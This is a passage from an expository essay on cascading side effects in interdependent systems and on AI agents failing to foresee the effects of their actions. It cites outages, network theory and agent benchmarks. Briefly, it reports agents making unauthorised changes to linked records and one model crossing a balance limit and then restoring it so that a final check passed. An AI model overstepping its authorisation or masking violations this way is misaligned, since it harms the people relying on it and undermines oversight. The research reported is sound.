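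A manager would have trouble noticing this change day to day. Between R = 0.9 and R = 0.95, the share of chains that end immediately falls only from 41% to 39%. Most of the increase comes from rare, very long chains. Even at R = 1.1, about 82% of chains die out on their own. The others continue until they run out of systems that can react.

In the freight case without slack, nine of the ten events were reactions, an average of 0.9 reactions per event. One chain is far too little to estimate R for a company, and the model also counts a $264 payment and a $4,500 deduction equally. A more serious weakness is that the model treats R as fixed. R rises as decisions use up stock, time and contract margins, because more of each later decision's effects then pass to other systems.

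### When two systems disturb each other

The chain model ignores which system affects which. A matrix, here a table of the effect of each system on every other, can include this. Take a warehouse and a transport department that each clear half of their own backlog every day. Each hour of backlog in one also adds c hours to the other the next day, because late trucks hold up crews and slow crews hold up trucks:

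warehouse tomorrow = 0.5 × warehouse today + c × transport today

transport tomorrow = c × warehouse today + 0.5 × transport today

A matrix's eigenvalues are the factors by which it multiplies certain patterns without changing their proportions. Here they are 0.5 + c and 0.5 − c, and the larger one applies to the pattern in which both backlogs are equal. A disturbance dies out only if every eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in size, so c must be below 0.5.

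Suppose the warehouse starts with ten hours of backlog and transport with none. With c = 0, the backlog halves each day, and the daily backlogs summed over time come to 20 hours. With c = 0.4, the warehouse has five hours and transport four after one day, and the combined backlog keeps shrinking by 10% a day. The sum is then 100 hours, and at c = 0.45 it would be 200. With c = 0.6, the combined backlog grows by 10% a day and reaches about 174 hours after 30 days, although each department still clears half its own backlog daily.

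The feedback between the departments causes this growth. If the links have strengths a in one direction and b in the other, the larger eigenvalue is 0.5 + √(ab). When either link is zero, this eigenvalue is 0.5, and any value below 1 means that a disturbance eventually ends. The disturbance can still grow first, and it may do a lot of damage. For example, if each hour of backlog in the warehouse adds two hours in transport the next day and nothing comes back, ten hours in the warehouse add twenty in transport. Orders in supply chains can grow in a similar way, which economists call the bullwhip effect.

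Researchers have applied both models to false statements that spread among language-model agents. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) uses a reproduction number like R and puts the critical boundary at a largest eigenvalue of 1. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) fits a related model to several arrangements of agents and reproduces the fast spread of errors through central hubs and the slower spread through decentralised groups.

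In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how each agent in a workflow responded to errors in its input. They expressed these responses as matrices and combined them along the workflow to predict how strongly errors would reach the final output. The predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects, compared with 0.47 for a regression that skipped the intermediate steps. This is good evidence that local measurements can predict effects on a whole system, at least for errors in question-answering. Nobody appears to have run the same test on side effects in a company's software.

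A smaller eigenvalue does not always mean less error, however. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Parks and Alharthi, 2026) compared a chain of agents with a star, where a judge combines the answers of four agents, and a mesh, where agents criticise each other's answers and vote. The chain had the largest total error, about 2,094, compared with 1,241 for the mesh and 1,184 for the star. Yet it should have been the most stable, because its eigenvalue measure was 1 and the others' was 10. Every agent added a small new error, and the chain passed these on while the other arrangements averaged them out. The study covered only three arrangements and one small model, but the point also applies to the freight agent. It makes hundreds of decisions a day, so the systems around it must absorb a steady stream of disturbances. With c = 0.4, one new hour of delay a day keeps the combined backlog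 at about ten hours permanently.

### Disturbances that outlast their cause

In both models, the source of the trouble at least stops adding more once it is removed. Some systems stay in a bad state even after the source is gone, which engineers call a metastable failure. In *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) simulated a server that can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 9.5. Clients that get no answer within nine seconds try again, up to three times. When they raised the load to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds and then returned it to 9.5, the queue was still full 600 seconds later.

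With spare capacity of half a request a second, or 5%, the server should have cleared a queue of 100 in a little over three minutes. But with about 90 requests waiting, a new one takes more than nine seconds, so the client gives up and sends it again. The server then spends its time on requests that clients have already abandoned. The server recovered quickly from the same shock when the load was 8 requests a second, which left 20% of its capacity spare.

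Farahbakhsh and colleagues trace such failures to parts that each restore order on their own but disturb one another when combined. In one case, a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users ran a program that kept a minimum number of servers active. If a server stopped sending its regular signal, the program put it to sleep and woke another. After several servers crashed, the remaining ones became overloaded and missed their signals, so the program put them to sleep too. Waking a server took longer than putting one to sleep, so the replacements started with too few others to share the load and soon missed signals too. The number of active servers kept swinging up and down even after the crashed ones had recovered.

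Putting an unresponsive server to sleep is locally sensible, but the timing caused the failure. Farahbakhsh and colleagues proved that, under simplified conditions, the program would recover if it waited for all pending wake-ups to take effect before sending each sleep command. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a study of 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, in which repeated requests were what most often kept the failure going. At least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in a decade were metastable failures.

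### Why interdependent networks can fail abruptly

Physicists have found another kind of threshold in networks that depend on each other. For example, power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) studied two such networks mathematically. They removed a share of network A's nodes at random, which disabled each removed node's partner in network B. Any node cut off from the main cluster of its own network then failed, and so did its partner in the other network. The losses passed back and forth until no more nodes failed.

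As nodes are removed from a single random network with an average of four links per node, its main cluster shrinks smoothly and disappears once about 75% of the nodes are gone. Two interdependent networks of the same kind collapse once about 39% are gone. At that point, the share of all nodes still working drops abruptly from about 31% to almost none, whereas a single network with the same 39% gone would still have more than half of its nodes working. The number of stages in which failures pass back and forth between the two networks also rises steeply near the threshold, much as chains lengthen when R approaches 1.

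Buldyrev and colleagues found that highly connected hubs make interdependent networks more vulnerable to random failures, although such hubs make a single network more robust. A hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in another and fail when that node fails.

These results assume very large networks with random links and partners, where every node depends on exactly one partner, a node outside the main cluster is useless, and nobody repairs anything. A company has dozens of systems rather than millions, many of its dependencies run in one direction, and a warehouse that loses its data connection can still unload a truck. The exact thresholds therefore don't apply to a company's own software. Still, if systems need each other to work, slow, mild deterioration in the past is weak evidence that the next loss will be mild. Making systems partly independent may restore the gradual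 decline. A follow-up by Parshani and colleagues, cited in *Modeling and Analysis of Cascading Failures in Interdependent Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018), reports that weaker coupling removes the abrupt jump.

### Normal accidents and the case against them

Perrow developed a more general argument after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. It starts from the premise that small failures will always occur, because parts break, procedures have gaps and operators make mistakes. In *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents*, Perrow (2011) argued that even good regulation and careful planning cannot eliminate such failures.

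The argument also depends on two properties of the system, interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other outside the planned sequence, so small failures combine in ways that operators don't expect and can't quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, the combined effects spread before anyone can understand what is happening and step in. A further premise is that the usual safeguards do not help enough, because backup devices add parts and therefore new interactions. In 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature at the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

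Perrow concluded that systems with both complex interactions and tight coupling will have some accidents that nobody can foresee or prevent. He called these accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, though they may be rare. Complex interactions also require local staff who can improvise, while tight coupling requires strict central control, and Perrow thought that no organisation could fully provide both.

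Researchers who study "high-reliability organisations" disputed this conclusion. They looked at aircraft carriers, US air traffic control, power-grid management and firefighting teams, and argued that some complex, tightly coupled operations have very few accidents. They attributed this to leaders who put safety first, constant learning from near misses, extensive backup, and a culture that lets staff act locally within central rules.

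Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticise both normal accident theory and high reliability theory. They point out that air traffic control is safe largely because its designers loosened the coupling by dividing airspace into separate sectors and keeping wide gaps between aircraft, which leave time to correct a mistake. Aircraft carriers in peacetime can delay or divert flights. These examples support Perrow's view of coupling more than they refute it. But the three also think Perrow was too pessimistic, because he considered only redundancy as a remedy. Engineers can also simplify a system, separate its parts or remove a hazard. They can limit harm without predicting its cause, as shipbuilders do with lifeboats.

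This criticism seems right. The premises show that tight coupling and complexity make some accidents very hard to prevent, but not that a system must keep both properties. Dulac and colleagues also note that accidents can happen when every component works but the components interact unsafely. This fits an agent's locally sensible decision better than Perrow's focus on failures does. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that anyone who applies the theory to a particular AI deployment must describe the relevant interactions.

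### The AWS outage of October 2025

AWS published a description of its major outage of October 19 and 20, 2025. The programs involved were conventional automation with fixed rules, not language-model agents. The outage is still a useful test case because it shows how one fault spread through several systems that were each designed to recover by themselves.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* first describes how two programs maintained the address records for DynamoDB in Northern Virginia. Other programs use these records to find the machines that will handle their requests. One of the two programs, the planner, regularly wrote a new plan for which machines to list. Three copies of the other, the enactor, put the plans into effect. AWS ran the copies in separate locations so that the work would continue if one failed.

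An enactor checked once, before it started, that its plan was newer than the one in use. It then updated addresses one by one. On the night of October 19, one enactor fell far behind. The AWS engineer Craig Howard explained in a talk, transcribed by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, that it had repeatedly failed to get the lock that let only one enactor change an address at a time, and had waited after each attempt.

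Meanwhile, a second enactor applied a much newer plan and started a clean-up that deleted very old plans. At that moment, the slow enactor wrote its old plan over the new one, relying on a check that had been correct when it ran but was now out of date. The clean-up then deleted the old plan, which had just become the active one, leaving the address record empty. The enactors could not repair this because each update had to save the previous plan for a possible rollback, and the code could not handle a missing plan.

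New connections to DynamoDB began failing at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers identified the cause by 12:38 a.m. and restored the record at 2:25 a.m. Customers could connect again by 2:40 a.m., once the old lookups cached on their systems had expired.

The problem had already spread to EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers. A management program there holds a lease, a temporary right of control, on each physical machine and renews it every few minutes. Renewal required DynamoDB, so leases expired throughout the night while the database was down. When it came back, the program tried to renew so many leases at once that attempts timed out before finishing, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this state. At 4:14 a.m., engineers began to limit incoming requests and restart some of the management machines, and by 5:28 a.m. all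 the leases were back.

New servers could now start, but the system that had to send each one its network settings had a large backlog, so servers came into service before they could communicate properly. The load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, ran health checks that failed on these machines and then succeeded soon afterwards. As a result, the health-check system kept removing working capacity and putting it back. This extra work slowed the health checks, which triggered an automatic rule that removed more capacity. Engineers switched that rule off at 9:36 a.m. The network backlog cleared at 10:36 a.m., and EC2 returned to normal at 1:50 p.m.

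Most of the knock-on effects ended within twelve hours of the repair to the address record, but some databases were unusable for more than a day. The outage had left a backlog of work that remained after the repair. Some of this work timed out and created more work, as in the server simulation by Alvaro and colleagues. Each recovery also sent a burst of activity to the next system, and engineers had to lift their emergency limits slowly to avoid another collapse. At Redshift, the AWS data-warehouse service, an automatic repair prolonged the problem by trying to replace machines whose credentials had expired. No new servers were available, so databases remained unusable while they waited. AWS restored the last of them at 4:05 a.m. on October 21. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites an estimate by the firm Parametrix of $500 million to $650 million in direct losses for US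 companies.

The outage fits the ideas about coupling well. Servers that were already running stayed healthy because they did not need a new lease. Customers who kept copies of their tables in other regions could still use them. The three enactors support Perrow's point about redundancy, since a single enactor could not have raced against another. But AWS also plans to cap how much capacity a load balancer can remove during a failover and to limit new work based on queue length. These repairs support Dulac and colleagues, because they loosen the coupling without adding another backup.

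The outage began with a software defect, but its later stages come closer to a pure case of sensible decisions causing harm. Renewing expired leases, removing servers that fail a health check and replacing machines whose credentials have expired are all reasonable responses to the information available. An agent can repeat the slow enactor's mistake if it checks a booking at the start of a long task and acts on the result an hour later. It can also add to an overload by repeating failed calls. Unlike the enactor, an agent might notice that something is wrong and stop, or it might improvise a repair that makes matters worse.

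AWS also controlled every system in the chain, an advantage that many companies with agents lack. By 5:38 a.m. its engineers had switched off the planner and enactors worldwide, and they could limit requests wherever a queue grew. In the freight example, the broker, the warehouse, the trucking firms and the retailer each control only their own software, so nobody could have paused the whole chain.

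## Why an agent cannot easily foresee the consequences of its own action

If nobody can pause a cascade that runs through several companies, the best protection would be an agent that foresees it. The freight agent could then have kept the Los Angeles route or asked someone before rebooking. The argument that agents usually lack this foresight has five premises:

- An agent sees tool responses, and not the changes that follow its action.
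- The rules that react belong to other people, who often haven't documented them.
- These rules combine in more ways than anyone can test.
- The rules change, and so do the people who work with them.
- Feedback on a bad decision arrives too late for the agent to learn from it.

Each premise faces a serious objection, so the conclusion is only that foresight is hard. How hard it is varies between companies.

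The sociologist Robert Merton gave a similar account of human behaviour in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936). Merton considered ignorance the most obvious cause of unforeseen consequences. Sometimes too many circumstances interact for anyone to predict the result, and people rarely have the time or energy to find out everything they could before they must act. Another cause is error, such as assuming that an action that worked before will work again. A third is what Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest", when people want the immediate result of an action so much that they ignore its other possible effects. Merton also listed basic values, which can require an action whatever its consequences, and public predictions, which can change the behaviour they describe.

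In the formula from the first section, ignorance corresponds to the gap in the agent's information, and immediacy of interest corresponds to the gap in its goal. Better foresight closes only the gap in information.

### What an agent sees after it acts

*World of Workflows*, the ServiceNow test environment with over 4,000 business rules and 55 workflows, provides the most direct evidence on what agents miss. Researchers at Skyfall AI released it in January 2026. They gave agents 108 tools for managing users, IT incidents, company assets, help articles, orders and expenses. They also wrote ten constraints for the agents to respect, such as a limit of three active incidents per person. They did not tell the agents about the workflows that could make an ordinary action break a constraint.

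In one example, users may not receive an asset that requires a higher security clearance than they have. An agent has to assign assets D and E to a user who already has three assets. Both require exactly the user's clearance level, so both assignments look valid. But a workflow lowers the clearance of anyone with more than three assets by one level, so assigning D lowers this user's clearance. This triggers a second workflow that removes every asset the user is no longer cleared to hold. Under the rules as described, that includes D and any of the original three that required the old level. The agent receives only a message that the assignment succeeded, so it then assigns E, which breaks the constraint because the user's clearance is now too low.

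The agent could, however, have read the user's record again before assigning E instead of relying on the success message. By the standard in the first section, the second assignment might count as careless, because the constraint is about clearance and the lookup takes little effort. But checking again works only if the agent knows where to look. In another example from the same environment, one update to an incident produced 88 logged changes in four tables. Of these, 78 were new entries, many of them probably harmless routine measurements. To find the few changes that matter, an agent would have to search tables it never touched.

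To measure how much this missing information matters, the researchers ran the same 50 tasks, each about 13 steps long, in two versions. In one version, agents received only tool responses. In the other, they also received an audit log after every action, which listed the table, column, old value and new value of each change, including changes made by workflows. The table shows how often agents reached the goal, and how often they did so without breaking a constraint.

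| Model | Goal reached, tool responses only | Goal reached and constraints kept, tool responses only | Goal reached, with audit log | Goal reached and constraints kept, with audit log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% |

When GPT-5.1 saw only tool responses, it reached the goal in 11 tasks but broke a constraint in 10 of them. Checking only whether the goal was reached would have missed those violations. With the audit log, every model more often reached the goal without breaking a constraint, but each task cost about one and a half to three times as much because the models had much more text to read.

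### Missing information or weak reasoning

Missing information does not fully explain the violations, because giving agents the audit log did not prevent most of them. With the log, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best performer, reached the goal in 29 tasks but broke a constraint in 14 of them. Weak reasoning is one likely reason. Another is that the log arrives after the action, so it can help an agent avoid a violation on the next step but can't undo the last one.

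A second set of 50 tasks avoids this timing problem. Models read a finished sequence of actions and had to identify which constraint it broke and which action was responsible. They were right in about 4% to 6% of cases from tool responses alone, and in 24% to 42% with the audit log. With the log, they usually succeeded when a sequence contained a single violation, but did much worse when several violations overlapped and the sequence was about twice as long. Even when these models had the information they needed, they often lost track of it.

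In half of the benchmark's remaining 134 tasks, a model is given a series of changes and must infer the actions behind them. In the other half, which comes closest to testing foresight, it is given the actions and must predict every change they will cause. The score is the number of correctly predicted changes divided by the number of changes that were predicted, occurred, or both. For example, a model that predicts eight changes, five of them correctly, when ten occur scores 5/13, or 38%. The three models tested averaged between 18% and 22%. Some of the errors were unavoidable because the models were not given the initial state before the first action.

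*Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* repeats this exercise with invented business data and supplies all the relevant rules in advance. Four leading models from late 2025 and early 2026 scored between 38% and 42% with the rules and about 10% without them. In two cases examined closely, models identified 75% to 85% of the changes made by the first two rules in a chain, but only 4% to 11% of those made by rules near its end. They also tended to predict a change to one record where a rule changed several. Two cases is a small sample, but the pattern suggests that even an agent given all the relevant rules predicts the start of a cascade much better than its end.

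Models can also mishandle connected records when they can see all the records and the links between them. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave eleven models the complete starting state of an office's email, calendar and support tickets, along with ordinary requests. In 15.2% of runs, the model made an unauthorised change. For instance, when asked to reply to a customer about an outage, some models also commented on a linked internal ticket. These changes count as errors rather than cascades because the models made them directly, but they were about twice as common where records depended on each other or spanned several tools (21% to 22%) as in simpler settings (9% to 11%).

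The results from *World of Workflows* are limited to one platform and to models released in 2025. Experts studied the hidden workflows and designed tasks to trigger them, using only ten templates. They also told the agents to follow the listed steps in order. An agent that had to give an asset to one user and then transfer it to another could not skip the first step, even if skipping it would have avoided a trap. The figures therefore measure how agents perform when a trap is present, but not how often ordinary office work contains one.

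### Rules that belong to other people

An agent can look up a written rule before it acts, and trigger rules are always written down somewhere because they are software. *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* tests agents that can query the live system up to 15 times for active rules, current records and permitted values before predicting an action's effects. This raised the four leading models' scores from about 10% to between 30% and 32%, roughly 70% of the improvement expected from providing the complete set of rules. When cascades passed from one table to another, the agents that looked up rules did almost as well as models that were given them all. They did less well when two rules wrote different values to the same field, because the result depends on the order in which the platform runs the rules.

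Strong recent models also follow most of the rules they can find. *BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 tasks based on the procedures of a large payments company. Agents had to search 789 documents, some outdated or meant for other products, and choose among 601 business tools. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Sol completed 64.0% and 61.3% of runs without a fault. They broke a rule about how to do the work, or changed something they should have left alone, in only 4.0% and 5.3% of runs. Most of their failures were unfinished jobs. The comparison with *World of Workflows* is loose because the tasks and models differ, but it suggests that hidden rules caused many of the violations there.

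This objection holds only for rules the agent is allowed to read. Many companies restrict access to their configuration, and an agent without access has to guess. In the freight example, the rules of the warehouse's scheduling software and the terminal's billing system were on other companies' computers.

Some of the information an agent needs to foresee the effects of its actions isn't in any software. *Involving before Evolving* (Fiter, Lagrou et al., 2026) describes the tyre manufacturer Michelin, where staff rely on unwritten knowledge to judge how a decision will affect other departments. That knowledge may disappear when they leave. Michelin also keeps departments' data separate to protect confidentiality and make clear who is accountable for what.

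Asking people what they know may help an agent more than searching documents. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded in 43.3% of runs under normal conditions, 50.0% when it was given the right documents, and 70.0% when the opening request instead included everything the customer knew. The simulated customer answered every relevant question, but a real agent would also have to work out whom to ask. The freight agent could have asked the warehouse staff whether Friday was convenient, but they knew nothing about the trucking contract in Los Angeles.

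### More combinations than anyone can test

Suppose a company wanted to test its rules in advance instead of asking people about them. Its 55 workflows form 1,485 pairs and 26,235 triples, or 157,410 sequences of three if order matters. Its 4,000 business rules form nearly 8 million pairs.

Testing every triple of workflows is hard because a workflow's effect depends on the data. The workflow that lowers a user's clearance does nothing until the user has a fourth asset, so a test with two assets would show no problem. If each triple needed only one test, a program that ran one test a minute would finish all 26,235 in about 18 days. But if each workflow behaved differently in just ten states of the data, every triple would need a thousand tests, which would take about 50 years in total.

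However, most combinations of workflows can't interact. A workflow that handles expense claims rarely affects one that publishes help articles. If each workflow could set off only three others, there would be 165 direct links and 495 chains of three, and software could find them by listing which fields each rule reads and writes. The raw count therefore greatly overstates the problem within one platform. Such a list would still not resolve problems that depend on data thresholds or on timing, such as a race between a rule that runs immediately and one that runs in the background. No single company's list would include links that run through other companies.

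An agent needs to know only what one action will do to the records as they are now. If it can first try the action on an up-to-date copy of them, the number of other possible combinations hardly matters.

### Rules and people that change

A company could train a model on records of past actions and their effects, so that it learns how the company's systems react. *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* tests this on 27,243 recorded changes from 64 simulated companies. After this training, Google's Gemma-4-31B model scored 91.6% on cases like those it had learned from. On unfamiliar data and rules it scored about 41%, only three points more than it did without the training. One of the other two models still scored about ten points higher than it did without the training. Much of what the models had learned therefore applied only to the rules they had trained on.

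An agent that reads the current rules before each action avoids most of this problem. It can still act on an outdated rule if the rule changes between the lookup and the action, much as the slow program in the AWS outage acted on an outdated check. The fact that software rules change is therefore a strong reason not to rely on memory, but only a weak reason to doubt that an agent can foresee the consequences of its actions.

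People's behaviour is harder to look up. A warehouse planner who notices that the freight agent often moves deliveries to Fridays may schedule more staff for Fridays. The agent's next overtime forecast will then be wrong, even though no rule has changed. Merton's point about predictions also applies. If the agent announces that a dock will be full, other dispatchers may avoid it and leave it half empty. Agents at other companies may adapt in the same way, as in the supply-chain experiments described in the next section.

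### Feedback that comes too late

People often learn what a decision does by making it and seeing the result. In the freight example, the agent had made 6,600 further decisions before the first visible reaction. Fiter and colleagues describe a similar delay in large business decisions, whose effects may take days, months or years to appear and may be irreversible.

Waiting for information can cause a loss. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tasks, booking for priority delivery closes before the warehouse confirms that the goods are ready. To meet the delivery deadline, the agent has to book before it knows whether the goods will be ready.

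Feedback can mislead an agent even when it comes in time. Zhao and colleagues give the example of an account that holds $60 and must never fall below $20. The payment system accepts a $60 payment, which immediately breaks this requirement. A later refund restores the balance, so an agent that checks only the final balance finds nothing wrong. In four of its 150 runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reached its goal after crossing such a limit and then restoring the money.

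An agent may be able to learn about side effects in advance by experimenting. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* applies this idea to *World of Workflows*. After each practice task, a program looks for unexplained changes, proposes a hidden rule to explain them, and tests the proposal in a fresh copy of the environment. In one case, it proposed that the system raised the recorded cost of assets worth more than $10,000. Experiments with cheaper assets showed that the threshold was wrong and that the system altered costs whenever someone created an asset. Across four models, the program ran 64 such checks, which confirmed 50 proposals directly and 8 after revision, and left 6 unresolved. Of the 54 stored facts, 49 fully matched the real workflows, and the other five lacked some of the conditions under which they applied.

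The learned rules made four models from 2026 much more successful on 20 held-out tasks. Without special support, the models reached the goal without breaking a constraint in 20% to 35% of cases. With the rules and a program that checked each action against company policy, they succeeded in 65% to 80%. With the policy checks alone, they succeeded in 25% to 50%. Removing the rules cut GLM-5.3-Flash's success rate from 75% to 40%.

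The method suits places where an agent can experiment safely and see the results soon. The freight agent could have discovered the retailer's penalty by experiment only by delivering late. The 20 test tasks were also new variants of the same ten task types the program had practised on, so it had already encountered many of the relevant rules. *Ask the World Before Acting* (2026), another study of agents that test their environment, likewise used only controlled settings and cautions that the benefit may depend on how good the agent's observations are.

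### Better models and digital copies of a business

More capable models have already done better. With tool responses only, the late-2025 models completed 2% to 8% of the *World of Workflows* tasks cleanly, while the 2026 models completed 20% to 35% without special support. The 2026 models attempted only 20 of the 50 tasks, and the instructions may have differed, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The learned rules and policy checks raised the same 2026 models' scores by another 30 to 55 percentage points, which suggests that information still mattered at least as much as a newer model.

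Better reasoning also helps an agent decide what to look up. An agent with knowledge of the freight business may check with the procurement department whether a trucking contract has a minimum volume, although it can't infer the figure. Greater capability therefore weakens the premise about other people's rules, at least for common kinds of rule. It should also help models follow long chains, where their predictions were worst. But it can't reveal an unusual clause in a contract the agent has never seen, or make a retailer's deduction arrive sooner.

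An agent that makes hundreds of decisions a day also needs to be consistent. GPT-6 Sol completed an average of 61.3% of Zhao and colleagues' tasks without a fault in a single attempt, but only 40.0% in all three attempts.

The other common proposal is to give agents a model of the organisation in which they can test an action before taking it. Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, argues in *Why We Need a World Model for Work* that AI systems need such a model because they act in a digital world but affect people in a physical one. Workday doesn't show that anyone has built a model that meets this need.

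Some researchers train language models to simulate an agent's environment. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents one that predicts what an agent would observe after each action, which makes it useful for training other agents. But an agent usually observes only the tool response, so a simulator could reproduce the success message perfectly and still leave out the user's lower clearance. To help an agent foresee cascades, the simulator would have to learn from audit logs or from the rules themselves.

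A digital twin is a virtual copy of a real system that receives its data and predicts its behaviour. Fiter and colleagues are building one for Michelin, which so far covers only marketing and finance. A forecasting model uses past data to produce a likely future curve. Staff then adjust the curve and its range of uncertainty by hand, which adds some of their unwritten knowledge to the forecast. The program samples many random values from that range to show how the results could vary. But the tool predicts financial scenarios, not the effects of changing a particular record. Fiter and colleagues say it is unclear whether differences in how departments define their terms can be reconciled on a large scale. They haven't shown that the twin leads to better decisions, which would take a long study of several companies. They also consider automatic control "neither feasible nor desirable" for high-impact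 decisions and want people to make them.

A complete and current copy of a company's software would remove several of these obstacles. It would show the changes that tool responses leave out and make testing every combination unnecessary. Trigger rules that normally take weeks to react could run in seconds in the copy. But the copy would contain only what the company knows, and it would predict people's reactions poorly.

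In the freight example, a perfect copy of the company's own systems, including the shop's pricing program, the promised delivery dates and the trucking contract, would have let the agent predict the $390 loss from higher shop prices, the $4,500 deduction for the late order and the $900 for the missed minimum volume. These total $5,790, half of the actual losses of $11,570. Subtracting them from the $9,000 saving leaves an apparent gain of $3,210, so the agent would still have rebooked, and everyone together would still have lost $2,570. Predicting the late order might have led it to keep a few containers on the Los Angeles route. To predict the remaining losses, it would have needed current data from the customs broker, the warehouse, the terminal and the trucking companies. Some of them have a commercial reason to keep that data private. A trucking company, for example, loses some bargaining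 power if it reveals how many trucks it has free.

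## What happens when the affected systems are run by other agents

Most of the systems that reacted to the freight booking followed fixed rules, so anyone who knew all the rules could have worked out the result. That changes when other agents run the warehouse, the trucking firms and the competing shops, because each agent's next decision depends on what the others just did. Even two simple programs can push each other to a result that neither owner wants.

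### Two booksellers and a $23 million price

In spring 2011, a biology laboratory wanted an extra copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook from 1992. Amazon listed used copies from $35.54 and two new ones for more than $1.7 million each. Eisen, who headed the laboratory, tracked the two prices and worked out the pattern, which he described in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). Once a day, one seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's. Some hours later, the second seller's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's new price.

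If the more expensive copy costs $100, the first program sets its price at $99.83, and the second then sets its own at 1.270589 × $99.83, or $126.84. Each round therefore raises both prices by about 27%. The more expensive copy peaked at $23,698,655.93 on April 18. The next day, the cheaper one dropped to $106.23, and the other program followed with $134.97. From there, the same rules would push the price past $23 million again in only 51 rounds. *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (Anderson, 2011) reports that the price was back up to $237.19 on April 23, so apparently nobody had changed the rules.

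Each rule makes sense alone. The first seller wanted to be slightly cheaper than the competition. Eisen guessed that the second seller didn't own the book, and so had to charge enough to buy the other copy if an order came in. Prices rise without limit if the product of the two multipliers is above 1, and fall until one of the programs reaches its minimum if the product is below 1. Since the first seller undercut by only 0.17%, any mark-up much above 0.17% was enough to make prices rise.

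A product of exactly 1 is less dramatic and probably more common. In the freight example, the online shop's program raised a price from $20 to $21 for three days. Suppose a competitor's program matches the shop's price, and the shop's program matches the competitor's whenever stock is normal. When the delayed goods arrive, each program matches the other's price of $21, so both prices stay there until a person intervenes.

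A language-model agent would probably recognise that $23 million is an absurd price for a textbook, but it is less likely to object to a price that is 5% too high or an order for 20 cases when 12 would do. Supply-chain experiments are a better test because each order in them can look reasonable.

### The bullwhip effect and the Beer Game

Suppose customers buy four cases of beer a week from a shop. The shop buys from a wholesaler, the wholesaler from a distributor, and the distributor from a brewery. Each company wants to hold as much stock as it sold in the latest week. One week, customers buy five cases. The shop orders six, five to replace those sold and one to raise its stock. The wholesaler must replace six and raise its stock by two, so it orders eight. The distributor orders 12 by the same reasoning, and the brewery makes 20.

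One extra case at the shop has become 16 extra cases at the brewery. If customers buy five cases again the following week, the shop orders five, the wholesaler four and the distributor none. Orders swing more widely at each step from the shop to the brewery, which is called the bullwhip effect. Companies make it worse when they order in large batches, stock up during discounts, or order more than they need when goods are short.

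Management courses have used the Beer Game since the 1960s to teach how ordering decisions affect a whole supply chain. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, and each decides once a week how much to order. In a common version, a case in stock costs $0.50 a week and a case owed to a customer costs $1. Orders and deliveries take several weeks, players may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Demand starts at four cases a week, rises once to eight and stays there. The players all want to keep the total cost low, but many forget about beer already on its way and order it again.

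### Agents against student teams

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues gave all four roles to language-model agents. Each agent saw its own stock, backlog, latest order and latest delivery, and replied with how many cases to order. The comparison group was more than 100 students at Georgia Tech, in 12 teams.

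Over 20 weeks, the student teams' costs averaged 3,207. GPT-4o mini, an older model, incurred costs of 7,093, more than twice as much. The newer GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Maverick incurred 2,142 and 2,080. The lowest costs came from a very small model, identified as Qwen-3 4B in the paper's text but as Qwen2.5 3B in its results table. It incurred 728 without help and 652 in the best set-up, about 80% less than the student average.

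In that set-up, a central program sent every agent the week's customer purchase figures, and each agent had a spending limit. More information didn't always help. Adding five weeks of demand history and an analysis of its swings cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 69%, but the newer models did worse with these additions than with the current week's figure alone. Telling agents about stock levels or goods in transit often increased the swings.

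### Identical runs that end differently

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different orders. Long and colleagues ran each chain 30 times over 25 weeks with the same instructions and customer demand. GPT-5 mini's total cost averaged 3,927 but reached 8,644 in its worst run.

The differences between runs followed a pattern the researchers call the agent bullwhip. In week 15, for example, the retailer's order was nearly the same in every run, the wholesaler's varied more, and the distributor's and factory's varied most. The differences also grew from week to week within the same company. An order that is slightly too large in week 3 changes the stock in week 6, which changes the next order and eventually the supplier's backlog. The differences remained even when customers bought exactly four cases every week, so changes in demand couldn't have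 caused them.

The researchers also derived a lower limit for this growth. Each company aims to have enough goods in stock or on order to cover θ weeks of forecast demand, and its forecast gives the latest order a weight of λ. A random amount with variance σ² enters its target each week. The variance between runs in the orders of the k-th company, counting from the customer, is then at least

2σ² × (1 + Γ + Γ² + … + Γᵏ⁻¹), where Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² / (2 − λ)

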